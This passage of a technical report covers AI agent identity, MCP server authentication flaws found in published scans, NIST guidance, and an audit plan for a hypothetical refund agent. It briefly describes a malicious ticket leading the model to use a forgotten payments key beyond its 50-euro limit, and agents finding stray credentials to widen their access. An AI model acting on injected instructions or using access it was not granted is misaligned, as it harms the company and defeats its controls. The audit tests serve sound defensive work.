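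The 95.8% figure covers only servers that offered dynamic registration, and the most common flaw is in dynamic registration itself. The researchers also had to leave out servers with strict access controls, which are probably better protected. The result is strong evidence that open registration usually lacks basic checks, but it isn't an estimate for all MCP servers.

Flaws in OAuth systems were already common before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a test published in 2022 in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Parts of the problem are worse in MCP. Attackers could get around PKCE at 68.1% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the providers in the 2022 test that supported it.

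The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They reported the flaws and obtained nine CVE identifiers, which are public reference numbers for vulnerabilities. Seven of the nine were for open registration.

### Why a later audit found less OAuth

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examined 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The corresponding figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers that required no authentication with those that used static keys.

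Differences between the samples explain at least part of the gap. Padilla searched eleven sources, including software package registries, MCP directories and a site where people host AI demonstrations, so the sample may contain more hobby projects. More importantly, Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it opened a session when asked. Servers that replied with an authentication error didn't go through the full tests, which excluded any OAuth server that demands a token at the start. Padilla acknowledges not knowing the size of this bias.

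A server can also lack OAuth and still require authentication. Some of the 380 servers used static tokens or API keys, although Padilla's discussion at one point calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated". One of Padilla's four scans separately counted the servers that let anyone use their tools, and found 106 out of 464.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
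| No credentials of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's sample looks worse on the first measure and better on the second. The two studies are not evidence that security improved or declined between them.

Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. One server can have many such tools, so the number of affected servers may be lower. Such a tool threatens the server's own workload identity, because a stranger's command runs inside the server's process or container. If the server uses SPIRE, the command may be able to connect to the Workload API and collect the server's SVID, just as a generated script could collect the refund agent's.

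A tool that downloads web pages can create a similar problem. Cloud machines get their credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address, and one server's download tool accepted any address. When Padilla gave it the metadata service's address, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A metadata service normally answers in milliseconds, so the delay could have been a timeout. It is therefore weaker evidence that the tool could reach the service than Padilla, who treats it as confirmation, suggests. The developer still fixed a real weakness by restricting the tool to approved addresses.

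Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. An investigator who has only a server's address from a log may find nothing there, so Acme should also record the verified name of each service.

The two studies explain the missing authentication differently. Padilla notes that MCP began with programs on the user's own computer, where the operating system kept other people out. Developers can now put such a server on the internet with one command, and the quickest way to do it leaves the server without authentication. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that MCP went from no authentication requirement to a full OAuth framework in about a year, and that many developers built only enough to make connections work. Both explanations suggest that better defaults would help more than another optional standard.

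### Bad practice inside companies

Internet scans can't measure what companies do on their own networks. The survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite on shared API keys and independent agent identities fill some of that gap, but they count organisations, so a company with one experimental agent counts as much as a company with thousands. The figure for shared keys also can't be compared directly with the 29% of MCP servers that use static credentials, because a static key may be used by only one program.

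NIST described the most common bad habits in August 2026, drawing on public comments and conversations with companies. It didn't measure how common each one is:

- **Shared credentials:** People give agents their own passwords, and the logs then can't show who acted.
- **Long-lived keys:** Developers equip agents with API keys because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running. They often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.
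- **Broad access:** Companies grant wide roles, and agents use them in ways nobody expected. Even a tightly limited agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access.
- **Local user accounts:** An agent on an employee's laptop runs under the employee's account, with all of that person's permissions.
- **Too many approvals:** NIST compares approval fatigue to attacks that send someone login prompts until they accept one.

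Forgotten credentials matter even for a well-designed agent. Acme might limit the refund agent to 50 euros but leave an old payments key in the same container. If a malicious ticket led the model to find and use the key, the limit would not apply.

NIST also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A server might ask Alice which of two orders a customer means, but a malicious server could ask for her password, which would bring back the credential sharing that OAuth was designed to avoid. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

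### The state of NIST's project

The project that Booth and colleagues proposed in February has not yet produced a demonstration. Comments on their concept paper were due by 2 April. According to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the paper received more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still "planned".

The project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems with companies. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the original paper used "AI". In mid-November the project's status was "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and planned to publish more material in stages, taking comments continuously with no deadline.

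In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Acme can use the token guidelines now, and it shouldn't wait for a complete NIST example before checking its own agent.

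### What a commercial agent identity covers

Companies can buy some of this from their existing suppliers. Microsoft Entra's tokens, for example, let an auditor distinguish Alice's actions from the agent's.

The token fields Microsoft uses for agents don't identify the running copy, the model or the prompt. An agent's membership in a blueprint, Microsoft's parent application for a group of agents, doesn't show that it has a particular configuration either.

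A company that is comparing Microsoft's service with Amazon's, Google's or one it built itself should ask each supplier the same questions:

1. Does each agent have its own name, and can the service also identify one running copy?
2. Does the record include a responsible owner, and what happens when that person leaves?
3. Does the credential identify the user, and who confirmed that user's identity?
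4. If it specifies a model, did anyone measure the model, or did a developer type in its name?
5. Does a change to the prompt or tools affect whether the agent gets a credential?
6. Which of these features can customers use today, and which are previews or announcements?

The supplier should provide a real credential from a test account as well as a product description. A directory might list an agent's owner and model while the token that reaches the payments service contains neither. That can be a sensible design, but it means the payments service can't apply rules based on the owner or model.

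### Auditing the refund agent

Acme can check its refund agent in about a day if the right people are available. The auditor needs a test customer, a test order for 40 euros, and access to the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the payment program. The payments company should agree to the tests in advance and provide a test account so that no real money moves.

**1. The auditor lists every credential that can cause a refund.** The auditor should start with the payments company, because Acme may have forgotten some of its keys. The payments company can list every API key, registered client and trusted certificate authority connected to Acme's account. Each one needs a named owner and a current use. The auditor should also search the refund agent's container, settings and logs for keys that don't belong there.

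Then the auditor tries the old API key. If it still works, anyone who has a copy can avoid the new identity system completely.

**2. The auditor captures the credentials from one refund.** Alice asks the agent to refund the test order, and the auditor records the token and certificate that reach the payment program. The auditor should decode the token on Acme's own computer, because the operator of a public decoding website could use a live bearer token pasted there.

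Suppose the token contains this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "support-tools",
  "aud": ["refund-payments", "orders-db"],
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796470200,
  "exp": 1796556600
}
```

The token has several problems even if its signature is valid. `support-tools` could be any program in the department. The token works at two services and permits refunds of any amount. It lasts 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours, and nothing in it ties it to a key.

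| Where to look | Expected for Alice's refund | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` in the token | `alice` | A general account such as `support` |
| `act`, or `client_id` if the agent has its own registration | The refund agent's SPIFFE ID | No agent, or a name that several programs share |
| `aud` | `refund-payments` | More than one service |
| `authorization_details` | Order 58213 and 40 euros | Only a general scope |
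| `cnf`, which holds a hash of the sender's key or certificate | A hash that matches the refund agent's | No hash, and no other proof of possession |
| `exp` minus `iat` | 300 seconds | Several hours |
| Name in the certificate | `spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent` | A gateway's name, or one for the whole department |
| Lifetime of the certificate | About an hour | Months or years |

If Acme uses Microsoft Entra, a missing `act` claim is not a fault, and the auditor should check Entra's own fields instead.

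The fields show only what the authorization server issued. To check whether the payment program enforces them, the auditor should request 41 euros with the 40-euro token, then send the token from a program that doesn't have the refund agent's key. The payment program should refuse both requests.

**3. Checking for a shared key.** All four replicas of the refund agent properly share a name, so the auditor can't use it to detect a shared key but can compare their public keys. Replicas on one machine may share a key, but if the same public key appears on two machines, somebody has probably copied the private key.

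With SPIRE's default settings, the certificates on each machine should also change about 48 times a day. If the payment program's log shows the same certificate all day, the agent isn't using SPIRE's normal renewal, and a developer may have saved a long-lived certificate in a file.

An auditor can use the logs to detect another program using the agent's credentials. Suppose the refund agent's log contains 1,400 refund requests for a day, and the payment program's log contains 1,460 under the agent's name. The auditor should match the entries by transaction number. The extra 60 may be harmless retries after lost replies, but any request whose transaction number is missing from the agent's log came from somewhere else.

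**4. Checking for impersonation.** Alice makes one test refund herself in the support application and another through the agent. The auditor compares the two entries in the payment program's log. Both should identify Alice, but only the second should identify the refund agent. If the entries look the same apart from the time, the agent is impersonating her.

The nightly retries need a separate test because no user takes part. Their tokens should identify the refund agent in both `sub` and `client_id`. If a retry's token contains Alice's name, the agent is probably still using one of her tokens after her task ended. If the token contains the name of someone who left Acme last year, the problem is more serious, because Acme never removed that person's authority.

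The auditor should also request a token exchange from the authorization server using Alice's token and no actor token. If the server issues a token that identifies only Alice, the refund agent could impersonate her, even if it normally doesn't. Acme should then change the server's policy so that the server either refuses such requests or adds the agent's name to the token.

**5. Checking for an unattested model or prompt** The auditor sets up a test copy of the refund agent with its own SPIFFE ID and the same kinds of selectors as the real one. After the copy receives an SVID, the auditor makes a harmless change to its system prompt and restarts it. If Acme has packaged the prompt inside the registered image, the SPIRE agent should refuse to give the copy a new SVID. If the copy still receives one, no check at issuance covers the prompt.

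Next, the auditor repeats the test with a different model. If another company hosts the model, a refused SVID shows only that Acme checks the model's name, not its weights.

The audit report should therefore put each part of the agent in one of three groups:

| Result | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The system prompt in the image | The image digest matches the registered one |
| Stated | The hosted model's name | Acme's settings, or the host's reply |
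| Unknown | The weights behind that name | None, unless the host provides a signed report |

A token field such as `agent_model` belongs in the second group until the auditor finds out who measured the model and how. The token's signature proves only that the authorization server included the field. The auditor should also check that the log records a model version for each refund, since Acme will need that information if the host later reports a fault in one version.

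**6. Tracing the refund through the logs** The auditor gives a colleague only the payment's reference number and asks them to reconstruct what happened. The colleague should be able to find Alice, the refund agent, the replica, the ticket, the text the model received, the amount and the payee, all recorded under the same transaction number. If they have to guess the matching ticket from its timestamp, the records won't be reliable on a busy day.

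This is also a good moment to search the logs for complete tokens, which shouldn't be there.

**7. Revoke access and time the result.** The test agent requests a small refund every ten seconds. At 14:00:00 an administrator disables the agent at Acme's authorization server, and the auditor records the time of the last successful request. If the agent's newest token was issued at 13:59:50 and lasts five minutes, the last success should come by 14:04:50, plus any small allowance the payment program makes for clock differences.

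A later success has three likely causes, and the log entry for that request can distinguish them:

- If the token had expired, the payment program isn't checking `exp` properly.
- If the token was issued after 14:00:00, the authorization server is still giving the agent new ones.
- If the request used a different credential, the agent has another way in, perhaps the old API key.

The auditor should repeat the test with Alice's account suspended and the agent still enabled. Refunds under her name should stop, but the agent should still work for her colleagues. These results would confirm that the payment program checks both identities.

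The payments company needs its own timed test because it issues its own access tokens. Acme should send its revocation signal, keep accessing the test account with a token that the payments company issued earlier, and compare the time until the token stops working with the maximum delay in the contract. If the payments company keeps accepting the token for a full day, Acme has found a delay that it couldn't have detected by inspecting its own systems.

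**8. Test any MCP server that Acme runs.** Acme should first try to list and call its tools without a token. If the server uses OAuth, the auditor can then repeat the main tests from Zhou and colleagues:

1. Register a client with a redirect address on an unrelated domain.
2. Start a login without PKCE.
3. Change the redirect address in a genuine client's login request.
4. Redeem the same login code twice.
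5. Check that the consent page shows where the code will go.

The server should refuse the first four requests. Acme should send them again after each software update, and repeat the rest of the audit whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool may come with a credential that wasn't on the first list.
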